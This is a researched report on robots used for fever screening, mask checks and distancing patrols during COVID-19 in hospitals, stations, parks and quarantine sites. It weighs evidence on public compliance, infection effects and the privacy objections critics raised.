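Corridors are flat and their walls don't move, so a wheeled robot can map them once and reuse the map. The China Mobile robot in EMSD's list builds a map, patrols a planned route at set times, monitors a chosen spot and recharges itself when its battery runs low. iChongqing reported that the indoor robot Cruzr was to patrol only within a marked-out area at Chongqing North Railway Station.

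Lifts and stairs are the main obstacles. *Introducing a healthcare-assistive robot in primary care* (Tan, Yusoff and colleagues, 2023) describes HIRO, a wheeled robot at Tampines Polyclinic, a public clinic in Singapore. It moved at about 0.5 metres per second, slowed down when it detected an object 30 centimetres away and stopped at 15 centimetres. In 2022 it still couldn't use lifts, and its developers were planning software to recognise a downward staircase. A hospital that wants one robot to cover several floors therefore has to connect it to the lifts. H+ Yangji Hospital in Seoul did this for a delivery robot that takes medicines from the fourth-floor pharmacy to nurses' stations on floors five to eight. Staff call the robot and send it off through a website. LG Uplus, the phone company that supplied it, describes the system in *LG유플러스, 자율주행 'U+약제배송로봇'이 H+양지병원 일손 거든다* (2021).

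Owners can also install their own wireless network instead of relying on a public one. According to Koo's *5G Robots Detect Fever and Mask Non-Compliance at Airports*, a group of companies led by the mobile operator SK Telecom built a 28-gigahertz 5G base station at Incheon International Airport in South Korea to serve places such as the arrival hall. The airport's robot could then work alongside other equipment, as the Maryland robot did with its wall camera. Robots and kiosks checked Terminal 2 passengers for fever and missing masks and directed suspected cases to testing. Separate video analytics monitored for fires, falling baggage and people who had collapsed. Koo's information comes from the science ministry, which gave no detection rates.

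Crowds are harder to deal with indoors. According to The Robot Report, a robot at a subway station in Xiamen, China, checked temperatures where about 13,000 people passed each day, and its makers claimed an accuracy of 0.3 °C. If it had the average specificity of the thermal cameras in the studies described earlier, about 92 per cent, and nearly everyone was healthy, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, or roughly one a minute over sixteen hours.

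A building's most useful feature is its door, where an organisation can make each person stop, face a camera at close range and wait for a result. This is much closer to how the FDA wants temperatures measured than a patrol through a crowd. Staff with a second thermometer can stand a few steps away.

### Antwerp: a check at the entrance

In early June 2020, University Hospital Antwerp in Belgium began using Cruzr, a robot made by the Chinese company Ubtech, to screen arriving patients. The Belgian company Zorabots supplied it. Rossignol and Levaux, reporting for Reuters, and Euronews (2020) describe the procedure:

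1. The patient answered questions online or at a kiosk and received a QR code.
2. The robot scanned the code and reviewed the answers.
3. It measured the patient's temperature and checked that a mask covered both mouth and nose. If the mask had slipped, the robot prompted the patient to adjust it.
4. If everything was in order, a green light told the patient to go on to the appointment.

When the robot detected a problem, it alerted the patient or staff, according to IO+'s *Autonomous robots check patients in at Belgium hospitals*. Michaël Vanmechelen, who manages the hospital's operating theatres, said the robot could direct people with signs of fever to a separate area.

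The hospital already had thermal cameras at the entrance, and the robot replaced the person who watched them. Zorabots' chief executive, Fabrice Goffin, argued that a robot was better than a fixed terminal because it could go up to people and speak to them in their own language. A robot gains little from moving around where every patient has to stop anyway, so its languages probably mattered more. The number of languages is uncertain, since Euronews gives 34 and Rossignol and Levaux give more than 53.

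Vanmechelen wanted more checks without long queues. The hospital normally received about 2,000 patients a day, so one robot working for ten hours would have 18 seconds for each of them. At the same 92 per cent specificity as above, it would flag about 150 healthy patients a day. A hospital can handle these false alarms better than a park patrol can, because nurses are nearby to take the temperature again.

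This robot seems more likely to have saved money than Spot in Singapore. The hospital rented it for 1,000 euros a month, and such robots typically cost 30,000 euros to buy. An employee would cost far more than the rent, so the hospital probably saved money if the robot meant that no staff had to stand at the door.

All of this comes from press reports that rely on the hospital and its suppliers. Vanmechelen told IO+ that the robot had made the hospital safer for patients and staff but gave no figures for infections, fevers detected or staff hours. Goffin said the robot would not test for COVID-19 and could only provide useful signs. It is unclear from the reports how long the hospital kept patients' answers, or whether it stored temperatures or pictures.

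### Yongin: a robot inside a tracking system

Yongin Severance Hospital, south of Seoul, opened in its present form in March 2020 with 5G, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth networks throughout. SK Telecom's robot Keemi began operating there on 19 April 2021, as Cho reports in *SKT and Yongin Severance Hospital First to Commercialize '5G Hybrid Disinfection Robot'*. Unlike the robot in Antwerp, Keemi drove itself around the hospital at all hours. It checked visitors' temperatures and masks and disinfected rooms with ultraviolet light. When its camera detected more than four people close together, it played a message telling them to keep their distance, according to Song (2021) in *SKT disinfection robot can detect and break up large groups*.

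Cho writes that Keemi used artificial intelligence to "identify visitors' faces", which could mean facial recognition. Aju News, which calls the robot BINU, describes the same step as part of taking a temperature. That only requires the software to locate the face, so face detection seems more likely than recognition.

Keemi constantly reported its position to a central program, and its makers linked it to the hospital's real-time location system. That system tracked people who wore a beacon, a small device that broadcasts its location. If one of them was found to be infected, the software looked up where they had been since two days before their symptoms began, whom they had met and for how long. Korea Biomedical Review quotes Park Jin-young, who directs the hospital's digital healthcare centre, as saying that this took 5 to 30 minutes. The hospital could then close only the affected areas.

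The system held 14 days of data in its working memory, but it could fetch older records from another server. Park said that wearing a beacon required consent, so a visitor could refuse one, but it is much harder to avoid a camera that drives along the corridor. Park's account covers the beacons and not Keemi, so it is unclear whether the robot's pictures or temperature readings ended up in the same records. It is also unclear whether a high reading alerted a nurse.

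SK Telecom published one test result, that the robot's ultraviolet lamp removed 99.9 per cent of several kinds of bacteria. That test did not measure how well Keemi detected fevers, masks or groups. On the day the robot started work, the company and the hospital said they expected it to reduce risks and costs. The hospital's guide robots from another company, LG Electronics, also patrolled late at night with built-in cameras (Asia Economy's *LG Electronics Supplies Non-Face-to-Face Robots to Yongin Severance Hospital*). Corridors are nearly empty at that hour, so these robots could work much like ordinary security guards.

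### What other hospitals add

In August 2020 LG Uplus installed a gate at H+ Yangji Hospital that checked faces, temperatures and masks in 0.2 seconds and automatically refused entry to anyone who had a temperature of 37.5 °C or above or wasn't wearing a mask (LG Uplus' *LG유플러스·H+양지병원, 영상분석 기반 '지능형 방문자 관리 시스템' 선보여* (2020)). It used facial recognition to match visitors against a list of registered faces.

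The same hospital was the first planned test site for a 5G robot with the same 37.5 °C threshold. Its makers said its readings could be off by up to 0.5 °C, so it might flag someone whose true temperature was 37.1 °C and pass someone at 37.9 °C. Staff in a control centre could watch its live video and take over. They could also look up its past checks, including cases of people without masks, according to Asia Economy's *A Quarantine Robot Warning "No Chewing with Mask Down" to Be Released*. A mistake by the gate is more serious than one by the robot, because the gate can keep a sick person out of a hospital until somebody steps in.

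Some entrance robots did more than check for fever and masks. Aymerich-Franch and Ferrer found 31 deployments, mostly in hospitals, in which a robot made a preliminary diagnosis from a questionnaire and a temperature check. It then sent people with symptoms to a video consultation or to staff in protective equipment. Zhao and colleagues consider Cruzr better suited to hospitals than Temi or Aimbot because it can also analyse patients' symptoms and vital signs. They warn that touchscreens can pass on infections, since coronaviruses can survive for up to five days on dry surfaces. At Tampines Polyclinic, staff had to clean HIRO twice a day.

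Of these cases, only the HIRO trial has a peer-reviewed study, and the people who ran the trial worked for the clinic's operator and the college that developed the robot. During opening hours in March and April 2022, HIRO stood near the entrance, checked temperatures and masks, and gave directions. When it detected someone without a proper mask, it played a general reminder rather than addressing that person. It disinfected the building after closing time, when its ultraviolet light could not harm anyone.

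Tan and colleagues surveyed 300 patients and visitors and 85 staff. Respondents first watched a three-minute video about the robot, and only 28.6 per cent tried it out, so the survey mostly measured opinions of a robot that people had seen on video. Respondents couldn't try the mask check because everybody in the clinic had to wear a mask. Tan and colleagues did not measure how many fevers HIRO detected or whether infections fell.

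There was also little research on fixed equipment. *Nurse, Give Me the News!*, a paper on a hospital's trial of an automated screening gate, found no rigorous earlier work on how such systems should operate or why staff and visitors might reject them.

### Railway stations and airports

Stations and airports also have gates and staff, but their passengers are in a hurry and far more numerous than a hospital's patients. In February 2020, Ningbo airport in eastern China began using a 5G patrol robot that could supposedly take ten passengers' temperatures at once from 5 metres away, with an error of 0.5 °C. When it detected a high temperature, it warned the staff watching the monitors and the other passengers, according to China Daily's *5G patrol robot helps monitor body temperature at Ningbo's airport* (2020). Airport staff also received live pictures, according to China Daily's *5G robot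 launched in Ningbo to fight against epidemic* (2020).

Warning other passengers might make them step back from someone who was ill. But by the earlier calculations, most fever alarms would be false, so the robot would mostly be singling out healthy people in front of strangers. No independent test supports the performance figures, which match the claims for Gosuncn's robots that the FDA's later warnings put in doubt.

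Guangzhou Railway Station went further in August 2020, with a robot that ran facial recognition on people it detected with a fever or without a mask. The robot also played a voice alert in these cases, and it could avoid obstacles and return to its charger on its own. The facial recognition worked through a mask with slightly less accuracy, according to CnTechPost's *Guangzhou railway station launches its first 5G patrol robot* (2020), which relies on a local newspaper. The station could therefore attach a name to an alert, although it is not clear which database the robot used or how long the station kept the match. CnTechPost also calls it China's first 5G patrol robot, which can't be right if Ningbo's was working six months earlier. It may have been the first in a railway station.

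Other stations gave their robots smaller jobs. Chongqing's Cruzr was also meant to answer questions about tickets and timetables, so the station would still have a use for it after the outbreak. During the Spring Festival travel rush of January 2022, Hefei South Railway Station used one robot to take temperatures at the entrance, another to sterilise the air and a third to clean the floors (Xinhua's *Robots used for COVID-19 prevention and control in Hefei South Railway Station* (2022)). Hefei is the only one of these Chinese cases with even a rough duration, and Xinhua, the state news agency, reported no results.

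Adding a fever check to an existing patrol robot could be fairly simple. In *Body Temperature Measuring System with Smart Patrol Robot*, a student project at the University of Hong Kong, Leung (2021) fitted a thermal camera to an indoor patrol robot that Hong Kong's airport had provided. A program emailed the thermal images. The plan was to use the system on arriving passengers.

### Captain Arjun at Pune

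A Pune team from the Railway Protection Force, the railways' own police, built India's best-documented station robot, Captain Arjun, with the help of technical experts. The force launched it on 12 June 2020 to screen passengers as they boarded trains. It took a passenger's temperature in half a second, displayed the reading and sounded an alarm if it was too high. It could also dispense masks and sanitiser, clean the floor and play health messages, and staff could talk to passengers through it in Marathi, the local language (The Tribune's *Robot 'Capt Arjun' scans passengers at Pune railway station* (2020)).

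Captain Arjun was a security robot from the start. Its two cameras used software to look for "suspicious activity", and the force's announcement, which Rail Analysis (2020) reprinted, also mentions keeping watch on "anti-social elements". The announcement does not define either term or give a detection rate. If the network failed, the robot could store recordings on board, but live alerts would not reach staff, who would have to rely on the siren.

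The alarm at Pune went off beside the passenger, so any staff on the platform could hear it and respond straight away. The railway also put fixed fever-screening systems in two large Mumbai stations to check several passengers at once as they came in. The railway published no comparison of the two methods, and every claim about the robot's value comes from railway officials at its launch.

Indian Railways now regards Captain Arjun as the start of its robotic policing (PTI's *AI-powered security robot to debut at Puri station ahead of Bahuda Yatra* (2026)). A successor, ASC Arjun, started work at Visakhapatnam station in January 2026 with facial recognition and a database of known offenders. In one case, the robot matched a man's face and alerted the control room, where a head constable checked the live video and called officers already in the station. They detained the man and a companion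 and dealt with both for travelling without tickets (The Statesman's *AI-powered Rail Robocop strengthens passenger security at Visakhapatnam Railway Station*). The railway publicised the case but did not state how many wrong matches the robot had made.

### Quarantine hotels and dormitories

The organisations in charge of hospitals and stations controlled who came in, and those in charge of quarantine buildings also controlled who went out. Somebody who disliked O-R3's messages could leave the reservoir, but people in quarantine had to stay where the robot was.

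In Beijing's quarantine hotels, small self-driving robots travelled the hallways, delivered food, bottled water and packages, and monitored the residents. According to Zhao and colleagues, the robots had loudspeakers for talking to residents and several high-resolution cameras, which they also used to navigate. Using robots for deliveries meant that staff made fewer trips through the building, which reduced their risk of infection.

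Detection is also much simpler in a closed corridor. When everyone is supposed to stay in their room, anyone in the hallway who isn't staff may be breaking the rules, so the software doesn't need to measure distances or look for masks. It is unknown whether the Beijing robots raised alerts automatically. Zhao and colleagues drew on news reports, which left out who watched the video, how long the hotels kept it and whether fewer staff or residents became infected.

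Singapore's police used their MATAR robots at a government quarantine facility as well as in the migrant worker dormitories described earlier, according to a single sentence in *Smart police robots*, from the Hungarian planning centre Lechner Központ. The detailed accounts of the dormitory patrols come from police officers and the government agency that developed the robots. They give no figures for infections avoided or hours saved, and include nothing from the workers who lived there.

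## Did people do what the robots asked?

A robot in a park could not fine people or stop them from leaving, so its reminders worked only if people chose to follow them. Researchers call this compliance. *A Matter of Height* (2025), an experimental study of whether a robot's height affects how willingly people do what it asks, defines it as doing something because somebody has asked, while having the option to refuse.

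A patrol can also have an effect even when nobody follows its messages. The robot's presence may deter some people from breaking the rules, and it may collect information that helps staff decide where to go.

### A test on a campus and in a park

When Fan and colleagues tried their four-legged robot on a campus and in a park, about half of the people followed its advice. Most of the others glanced at the robot and walked away, and some stopped to look at it.

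The team does not report how many people the robot addressed, so "half" could mean 5 people out of 10 or 50 out of 100. It also doesn't explain what counted as following the advice, so the figure may include people who glanced at the robot and left for some other reason. The biggest gap is that the team did not watch similar groups that no robot approached. Groups in a park often break up by themselves, and some of the people who moved apart might have done so anyway, or in response to a sign.

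The city had no COVID-19 patients at the time, which Fan and colleagues think made people less willing to comply. When they stopped people at random to ask their reasons, most of those who had ignored the robot said the pandemic was not severe enough to bother. People might well have complied more during an outbreak. Many also said that the robot looked like something from science fiction and made them curious, though their curiosity would probably fade if they saw it every day.

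People often keep walking when they encounter a robot in the street. Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti write in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* that the most common responses range from a brief interaction to virtually ignoring the robot.

### Choosing a voice from videos

Fan and colleagues chose the robot's voice using a survey of 218 adults, mostly students and staff at one of the team's own universities. The options were a man's voice, a woman's, a girl's and a computer-generated "neutral" voice. Each participant heard only one of them, in two videos of the robot approaching people and asking them to keep their distance. The robot walked towards a crowd in one video and towards the camera in the other. Participants then rated 11 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the team grouped these ratings into four scores.

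| Voice | Ability | Acceptance | Trust | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 3.90 | 3.67 | 3.91 | 3.96 |
| Female | 4.05 | 4.06 | 4.09 | 4.25 |
| Neutral | 4.06 | 4.08 | 4.20 | 4.31 |
| Child | 4.15 | 4.07 | 4.13 | 4.15 |

The male voice scored lowest on every measure, and the team chose the neutral one. The survey supports avoiding that male voice better than it supports choosing the neutral one, because only the differences in acceptance were statistically significant, and the other three voices scored almost the same on that measure. Each type of voice also came from a single speaker or program, so people may have disliked one man's tone rather than male voices in general. On a scale from 0 (most feminine) to 100 (most masculine), participants rated the neutral voice 64, closer to the male voice at 76 than to the female one at 49.

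Ratings of a video are weak evidence about behaviour in a park. Participants had already read what the robot was for and been asked to imagine being there, whereas a passer-by has a few seconds to work this out while doing something else. Agreeing with a statement is also easier than following the robot's advice, which can mean breaking up a conversation. One of the three statements behind the trust score was "I would follow the advice that the surveillance robot gives me". The neutral voice averaged 4.20 out of 5 for trust, yet only about half of the people in the street test did what it asked. This comparison is rough because the two groups were different people. The acceptance score has another problem, because its statements were about whether participants would "use" the robot on a campus, in a park or in a shopping mall, while a patrol robot approaches people uninvited.

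### Telling people off in a shopping mall

Takayuki Kanda's group at Kyoto University has studied robots that "admonish" people, or ask them to stop breaking a rule. In Japanese shopping malls, the offence was usually looking at a phone while walking. Schneider, Liu and colleagues report in *Stop Ignoring Me!* (2022) that their robot approached 160 such pedestrians over four days, and about half ignored it. This is close to Fan's result, but here the number of people is known.

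The team interviewed 19 of the pedestrians and concluded that those who ignored the robot were playing down the matter to themselves, which psychologists call trivialisation. People who know they are doing something wrong feel uncomfortable, and they can relieve the discomfort by stopping or by deciding that it isn't important. The team then changed the robot's behaviour to anticipate this reaction and approached another 167 people, significantly fewer of whom ignored it. Fan's pedestrians, who said the pandemic wasn't severe, may have been doing the same thing, though they also had some reason to say so because the city had no cases.

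How a robot approaches seems to matter as well. For the doctoral thesis *Study on Design of Robot-Induced Social Interactions*, Mizumaru (2023) first recorded a mall guard with more than nine years' experience. Twelve volunteers walked past the guard, pretending either to smoke where it was forbidden or to be lost. The guard walked faster towards the smokers, at 1.3 metres per second instead of 1.1. In 17 of 24 cases the guard also turned sharply at the last moment and cut in front of them, but never did this with the volunteers who pretended to be lost. The guard was unaware of doing either.

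Mizumaru programmed both styles into a wheeled humanoid robot and had it approach real shoppers who were using their phones as they walked. A hidden operator picked the targets. When the robot approached in the friendly style, 2 of 11 people put their phones away, compared with 8 of 13 when it cut in like the guard. People who looked up briefly and then went back to their phones counted as failures, a stricter rule than Fan and colleagues describe. The difference between the two styles is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). If one more of the 13 had ignored the robot, p would have been about 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. *Stop Doing it! Approaching Strategy for a Robot to Admonish Pedestrians* (2019) is an earlier report of the same experiment, so it does not add independent support.

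Mizumaru did not test whether human guards would have done better, but asked staff who worked as guards in the mall, and they said that about 80 per cent of people obeyed them. The robot's best result was 62 per cent, but it came from only 13 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 32 and 86 per cent. The guards' figure is an estimate from memory. One small incident favours people over robots. A shopper who had ignored the robot, saying there was no problem, had put the phone away by the time the human researcher came over.

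The study also did not compare the robot directly with a sign. The mall already banned using a phone while walking, so everyone the robot approached was breaking an existing rule. The robot got some of them to stop when the ban alone had not, at least at that moment.

### A guard robot that nearly everyone obeyed

A robot that managed the queue for a train ride at a children's event got the highest compliance. For *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (2024), Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues interviewed three professional guards about their work, dressed the robot in a guard's uniform and ran it for ten days. It guided 2,486 visitors and corrected people who stood out of line, failed to move up or waited near the end without joining. People did as it asked in 52 of 54 valid cases, sometimes only after a second or third request. Staff had to step in for the other two.

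| Robot | Request | People or groups addressed | Share who complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, campus and park | Keep your distance | No count | About half |
| Schneider and colleagues, first round, mall | Stop using your phone while walking | 160 | About half |
| Mizumaru, friendly approach, mall | Stop using your phone while walking | 11 | 18% |
| Mizumaru, guard-like approach, mall | Stop using your phone while walking | 13 | 62% |
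| Edirisinghe and colleagues, queue | Line up properly | 54 | 96% |

The uniform probably doesn't explain the gap between the queue and the malls. Edirisinghe and colleagues could not tell whether it caused anyone to comply, and of the 66 visitors who found the robot's guidance good enough to follow, only 4 mentioned understanding its role. Complying was much easier in the queue. People wanted to ride the train, so they couldn't just walk off, and lining up properly took almost no effort. Many had made an honest mistake. Parents also had their children watching, and one mother said she would obey in front of hers, but that the robot would annoy her if she were single. Visitors to a park during a lockdown had less reason to cooperate, since the robot was asking them to give up the company they had come for.

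A human operator also checked the possible offences the robot's software flagged, and rejected 39 of 101 as false. Without that check, the robot would have corrected people who had done nothing wrong, which would probably have reduced compliance. Four visitors said that whether they obeyed would depend on how well the robot could judge the situation. False alarms from patrol robots that addressed people without anyone's approval, as Xavier did with its screen messages, could therefore make the public less cooperative as well as waste staff time.

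### What made people accept or resent a robot

Edirisinghe and colleagues interviewed 87 adult visitors about the queue robot. Sixty had a positive impression of it and 6 a negative one. Of 73 visitors whom the robot had not corrected, 43 thought a correction would be easier to accept from a robot than from a person, often because they felt that a robot has no emotions and sounds less offensive. Another 17 expected no difference, and 6 thought a person would be more persuasive. Of 72 visitors, 23 preferred that a robot do the job, 19 preferred a human, and 30 had no preference or thought it depended on the event.

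These interviews include only 6 people whom the robot had corrected, and all 6 had obeyed it. Interviewers can easily miss people who dislike a robot. Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) drove two rubbish-bin robots around plazas in New York. In *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, they advise researchers to interview people who quietly avoid the robots as well as those who engage with them. They also warn that bystanders may behave differently if they connect the interviewer with the robots.

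Appearance affected how people felt about the robots. Visitors to the children's event called the guard robot cute, although some toddlers were scared of it. Spot's patrol in Singapore got a much worse reaction online, where some commenters said they would take a hammer or a shotgun to such a robot, according to *Creepy Robots of the Coronavirus Era* in Communications of the ACM. Tony Belpaeme, a robotics professor at Ghent University, thought Spot's tense, fast movements made it look nervous. Kerstin Dautenhahn of the University of Waterloo said that robots like Spot lacked the social skills to approach people properly. One principle of her field is that a robot should approach slowly and from the front to avoid frightening people.

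This advice conflicts with Mizumaru's result, in which more people complied with the robot that moved faster and cut in front of them. People may find it easier to ignore a robot they like. Belpaeme said that researchers knew how a robot could persuade people but not how it could coerce them, and called for research on what gives robots authority.

The robot's purpose matters too. Edirisinghe and colleagues' robot spent only 2 per cent of its working time correcting people and the rest guiding them, making announcements and answering questions. They recommend this balance because people tend to dislike a robot that only tells them off. Pandemic park robots mostly gave reminders and did little else. Robovie, a humanoid robot that worked in the Osaka football club Cerezo's shop in November 2020, came closer to the recommended balance. It gave customers directions and also asked people standing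 too close together in the queue to move apart (Daily Sabah, 2020). In what appears to be the same line of research, Edirisinghe and colleagues found that staff and customers liked a shop robot that combined both roles, but the researchers did not ask the customers it had corrected.

Bu and colleagues' robot only collected rubbish, but it drew complaints when they moved it to a triangular traffic island with a subway entrance and several pharmacies, where people were used to walking through in particular ways.

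It is harder to tell how much the operator's identity matters. One visitor to the queue thought the robot was speaking on behalf of a person, and a few said they would obey because its operator or other people were watching. This suggests that a robot's authority comes partly from the person operating it. In Tunis, a police officer spoke through PGuard during a curfew, but neither Mizumaru nor Edirisinghe and colleagues compared the same robot under different operators, so the effect of having a police operator is unknown.

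A less persuasive robot might still be worth using if the job is dangerous for people. Michael Perry of Boston Dynamics told Communications of the ACM that Singapore's authorities wanted robots in the park partly because someone had stabbed a distancing ambassador there a few weeks earlier. Edirisinghe and colleagues saw no aggression towards their robot, and one event worker said it was a mental relief to leave the corrections to the robot.

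### Does a robot's presence deter people?

Singapore's police hoped their MATAR robots would act as a deterrent in the dormitories, but experiments give little reason to think a robot's presence alone deters people much. ZME Science (2016) reported that in one experiment, people took as much food that wasn't theirs with a robot present as without one. Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University thought this was because nobody believed the robot could object or report them.

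Kyoto University's *Human-Robot Interaction for Symbiotic Robots in a Public Space in a City* describes a second experiment, which tested whether people follow a robot's example. Maeda, Brščić and Kanda showed people videos of either a person or a robot picking up litter. Watching the person made viewers less willing to litter, but watching the robot did not. Like Fan's, this was a video survey, and it has the same weaknesses.

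If Scheutz is right, a robot should deter people better when they know that it can react. Edirisinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Petisca and colleagues in which participants cheated less with a robot that intervened when they cheated than with one that didn't respond to what they were doing. So a patrol robot with a live link to police could have more effect than one playing a recording, if people know about the link. Someone who sees O-R3 repeat the same message to everyone could reasonably conclude that nothing will happen if they ignore it.

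### Information for staff

A robot can give staff useful information even if passers-by ignore it. During Spot's trial, software counted park visitors, and a Singapore transport official hoped that Xavier would reveal new trouble spots. Of these robots, only the queue robot has a measured result. The operator judged 62 of its 101 alerts correct. One event worker also valued the robot for watching the end of the queue when staff were too busy to do so.

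The robot's presence can make its counts a poor guide to how crowded a place usually is, because people may move apart as it approaches or gather round to look at it. A fixed camera has less of this problem. The information could affect people's behaviour only if an agency acted on it, for example by sending officers to different parks.

### Did patrols reduce infections?

Fan's team, Kanda's group and the clinic staff who surveyed people about HIRO measured behaviour or opinions, not infections. Fan's test took place in a city with no cases, so there were no infections to measure. Other researchers could not estimate infections prevented from compliance alone, because that number also depends on several further steps.

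Suppose a robot reaches 20 per cent of the groups standing too close together in a park. Half of those groups move apart, as in Fan's test, and stay apart for half of the time they would otherwise have spent together. The patrol would then remove 5 per cent of close contact (20% × 50% × 50%). Only the compliance rate comes from Fan's test, which did not measure how long people stayed apart. The other two figures are invented. The benefit would be smaller still if many of the groups were families, who can infect one another at home.

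An effect of that size would be very hard to detect. If close contact in a park would otherwise have caused 100 infections and the patrol prevented 5 of them, chance variation of about 10 either way would hide the difference. Researchers comparing parks with and without robots would need roughly 3,000 infections in each group to detect a 5 per cent difference. They would also have to know where people had caught the virus.

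It would be easier to find out whether robots protected staff. An agency could compare infections among officers who patrolled on foot and officers who worked through robots, as long as the two groups had similar duties and similar contact with colleagues.

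## Why did critics object to monitoring by robot, and what was the reply?

Nobody had shown that patrol robots reduced infections, so critics asked what the public was giving up for them. In *Temperature Screening and Civil Liberties During an Epidemic*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2020) argues that the first question is whether a device works, because one that works poorly offers less benefit to justify the loss of privacy.

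Such criticism made up a small part of the coverage. Of the 262 reports that Murphy's team collected in 2020, 45 focused on ethical concerns, and 17 of those, about one in fifteen of all the reports, were about surveillance or privacy, according to Berreby (2020), in *The pandemic has been good for one kind of worker*. The reports covered every kind of robot, though, including those unlikely to raise such concerns, such as disinfection robots.

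People disagreed about the robots. At Spot's trial in Singapore, one park visitor told the news agency AFP that it was "cute" and a useful way to see how crowded the place was, while a local resident, Simon Neo, found the idea "chilling in a way" (reported by Gadgets 360). An engineer liked that Xavier's footage could be reviewed if something happened, according to Gaubert's *New robots patrolling for 'anti-social behaviour' causing unease in Singapore streets*. But a writer for Techgoondu (2021), a Singapore technology site, wondered whether the country had moved a step closer to a surveillance society.

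These are the views of individual critics. Jiang and Cheng surveyed 1,667 people in China for *Public Perception and Reception of Robotic Applications in Public Health Emergencies* (2021) and found generally positive attitudes to pandemic robots. But they asked mainly about robots in medical care, and 93.6 per cent of the respondents had a degree or were studying for one.

### What the robots' defenders offered

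The best argument for the robots is that, without them, a person would have patrolled the park during lockdown, and in many places that person could fine or arrest people. Spot and Xavier could only remind them of the rules. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari (2023) see real risks in these machines but accept that fewer encounters with police can mean fewer occasions for force. They cite Chula Vista, California, where drone operators closed nearly a quarter of emergency calls without sending an officer. They add that a robot could in theory treat everyone alike, whereas American police stop Black people more often than white people.

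Defenders also pointed to the danger to officers, and to visitors who might catch the virus from them. *Robots Can Deliver Smart Policing In The Post COVID-19 Reality* (2020), a commentary in favour of police robots, mentions American officers without proper protective gear, spitting attacks on frontline workers in Australia, and the stabbing in Singapore.

Singapore's government also gave a shortage of workers as a reason, since the population is ageing. "The workforce is actually shrinking," Ong Ka Hing of HTX told AFP in a report published by CBS News, *Singapore trials patrol robots to warn people of "undesirable" behavior*. Unlike the danger of infection, this reason would still apply after the pandemic.

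Counting visitors can also help people without identifying anyone. According to GovTech, NParks ran a website where people could check how busy a park was before leaving home, and used thirty drones to show officers visitor numbers. Someone who sees that a park is full can choose another one without having to be reprimanded.

*Ethical Issues in Police Robots* (Szocik and Abylkasymova, 2021) discusses arguments for using crowd-control robots in a pandemic and calls progress in automation unavoidable. However, public opposition can stop a particular robot. New York's police ended trials of a robot dog, Digidog, in 2021 after widespread criticism.

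The defense that robots give gentle reminders also doesn't apply to every robot. Jacobin's *Fighting COVID-19 Is Not an Excuse for Attacking Civil Liberties* objects to Gosuncn's machines because they reported people to the police. Most of their fever reports would probably have been false alarms.

### A camera that moves

Isaacs and colleagues relay a warning that patrol robots would record anyone who crosses their path, not only people breaking rules. In an example from AFP's report on Xavier, one of the robots stopped in front of elderly residents watching a chess match. A robotic voice told them to keep one metre apart and stay in groups of five while the camera on top of the robot pointed at them. Anyone in the group who was following the rules was also on camera and heard the same message.

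Defenders reply that people in public places are on camera anyway. Knightscope says its robots involve "no form of surveillance to which one has not already been exposed". Camera counts in Singapore support this. The police there already had 90,000 cameras, about one for every 61 residents, and the authorities planned to at least double that number. Two Xavier robots with seven cameras each added 14.

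A patrolling robot also sees much less of any one place than a fixed camera does. Assuming Spot can see clearly for 20 metres in each direction, it would have a park bench in view for about 25 seconds of its half-hour route, or a little over 1 per cent of the time.

The objection is stronger if a robot follows somebody. Isaacs and colleagues argue that, unlike a fixed camera, a mobile robot could trail a person through the day and reveal where they get medical treatment or attend religious services. Xavier couldn't do this on its patrols, because officers set its route in advance. The Maryland robot did follow groups that walked off, but its software didn't identify them. A robot can follow people only if it chooses its own path or an operator steers it after them, so rules about routes would address much of this worry.

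A city with enough fixed cameras and facial recognition could trace people's movements without robots. A robot's mobility adds most inside buildings and in places with few fixed cameras, such as large parks. The robot dog that walked through apartment corridors in Shanghai was a greater intrusion than O-R3 on a reservoir path, even though both mainly played messages.

### Creepy or charming

Robots attract attention in a way that cameras on poles don't, and critics both outside and within robotics have objected to this. A spokesperson for New York's mayor called Digidog "creepy, alienating", Wray reports. Roboticists feared that alarming or hectoring machines would make people less willing to accept robots at home and at work, according to Communications of the ACM.

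The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, worries that the robots are too likeable. People take selfies with them, and a Los Angeles shopping district held a contest to name one. Knightscope valued its robot's media coverage at more than 5.8 million dollars. EFF calls the robots "a more playful way to normalize the panopticon". A panopticon is a prison designed so that guards can watch any inmate at any time. Making robots friendlier would address the complaint about Digidog but increase EFF's concern.

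People can usually see and hear a patrol robot coming, which helps them avoid it if they want to. Stanley thinks people should know when somebody is going to take their temperature and should always be free to leave. A robot that measures passers-by from 5 metres away meets neither condition unless it announces the check first.

### Could the robots identify people?

GovTech had ruled out using Spot's cameras to recognise individuals, but the government gave a narrower assurance about Xavier, telling AFP that it wasn't using the robots to identify offenders or take action against them during the trial. This left open whether Xavier could have identified people and what the agencies might do after the trial.

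A robot only has to supply a clear picture for facial recognition software to identify someone. The software turns the face into a list of numbers and reports a match if that list is similar enough to one it holds for a known person. The comparison can run on a computer elsewhere, and an agency can do it weeks later with stored video. GovTech's assurance would therefore be most reliable if the agencies kept only the visitor counts and deleted the pictures. Its promise to collect no personal data suggests something like this, but its announcement doesn't mention storage.

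Some suppliers advertised identification as a feature. According to its entry on EMSD's website, the Hong Kong patrol robot with a claimed temperature accuracy of 0.5 °C also offered facial recognition, could check people against a blacklist, and streamed and stored live video. EMSD marks the entry as a trial project, so it doesn't prove that a Hong Kong agency used the robot this way. The robot at Guangzhou's railway station did use such a combination.

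A robot can also recognise people by their phones, even if they wear a mask or hood. According to EFF, police in Huntington Park, California, told the city council that Knightscope's robots could detect nearby smartphones and read their network addresses. The company said that a robot could do this within a radius of nearly 500 feet (about 150 metres) and record how long a phone stayed and how often it had been there recently. An address doesn't include the owner's name, and many newer phones change theirs regularly to prevent such tracking. But EFF warns that police could use the information to work out who attended a protest.

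False matches would add to the harm. If a robot compares 10,000 passers-by with a list of 500 wanted people, it makes 5 million comparisons. Even if only one comparison in a million gives a false match, the robot would wrongly report about five people. These numbers are invented, but they show how false matches increase with the length of the list and the number of passers-by.

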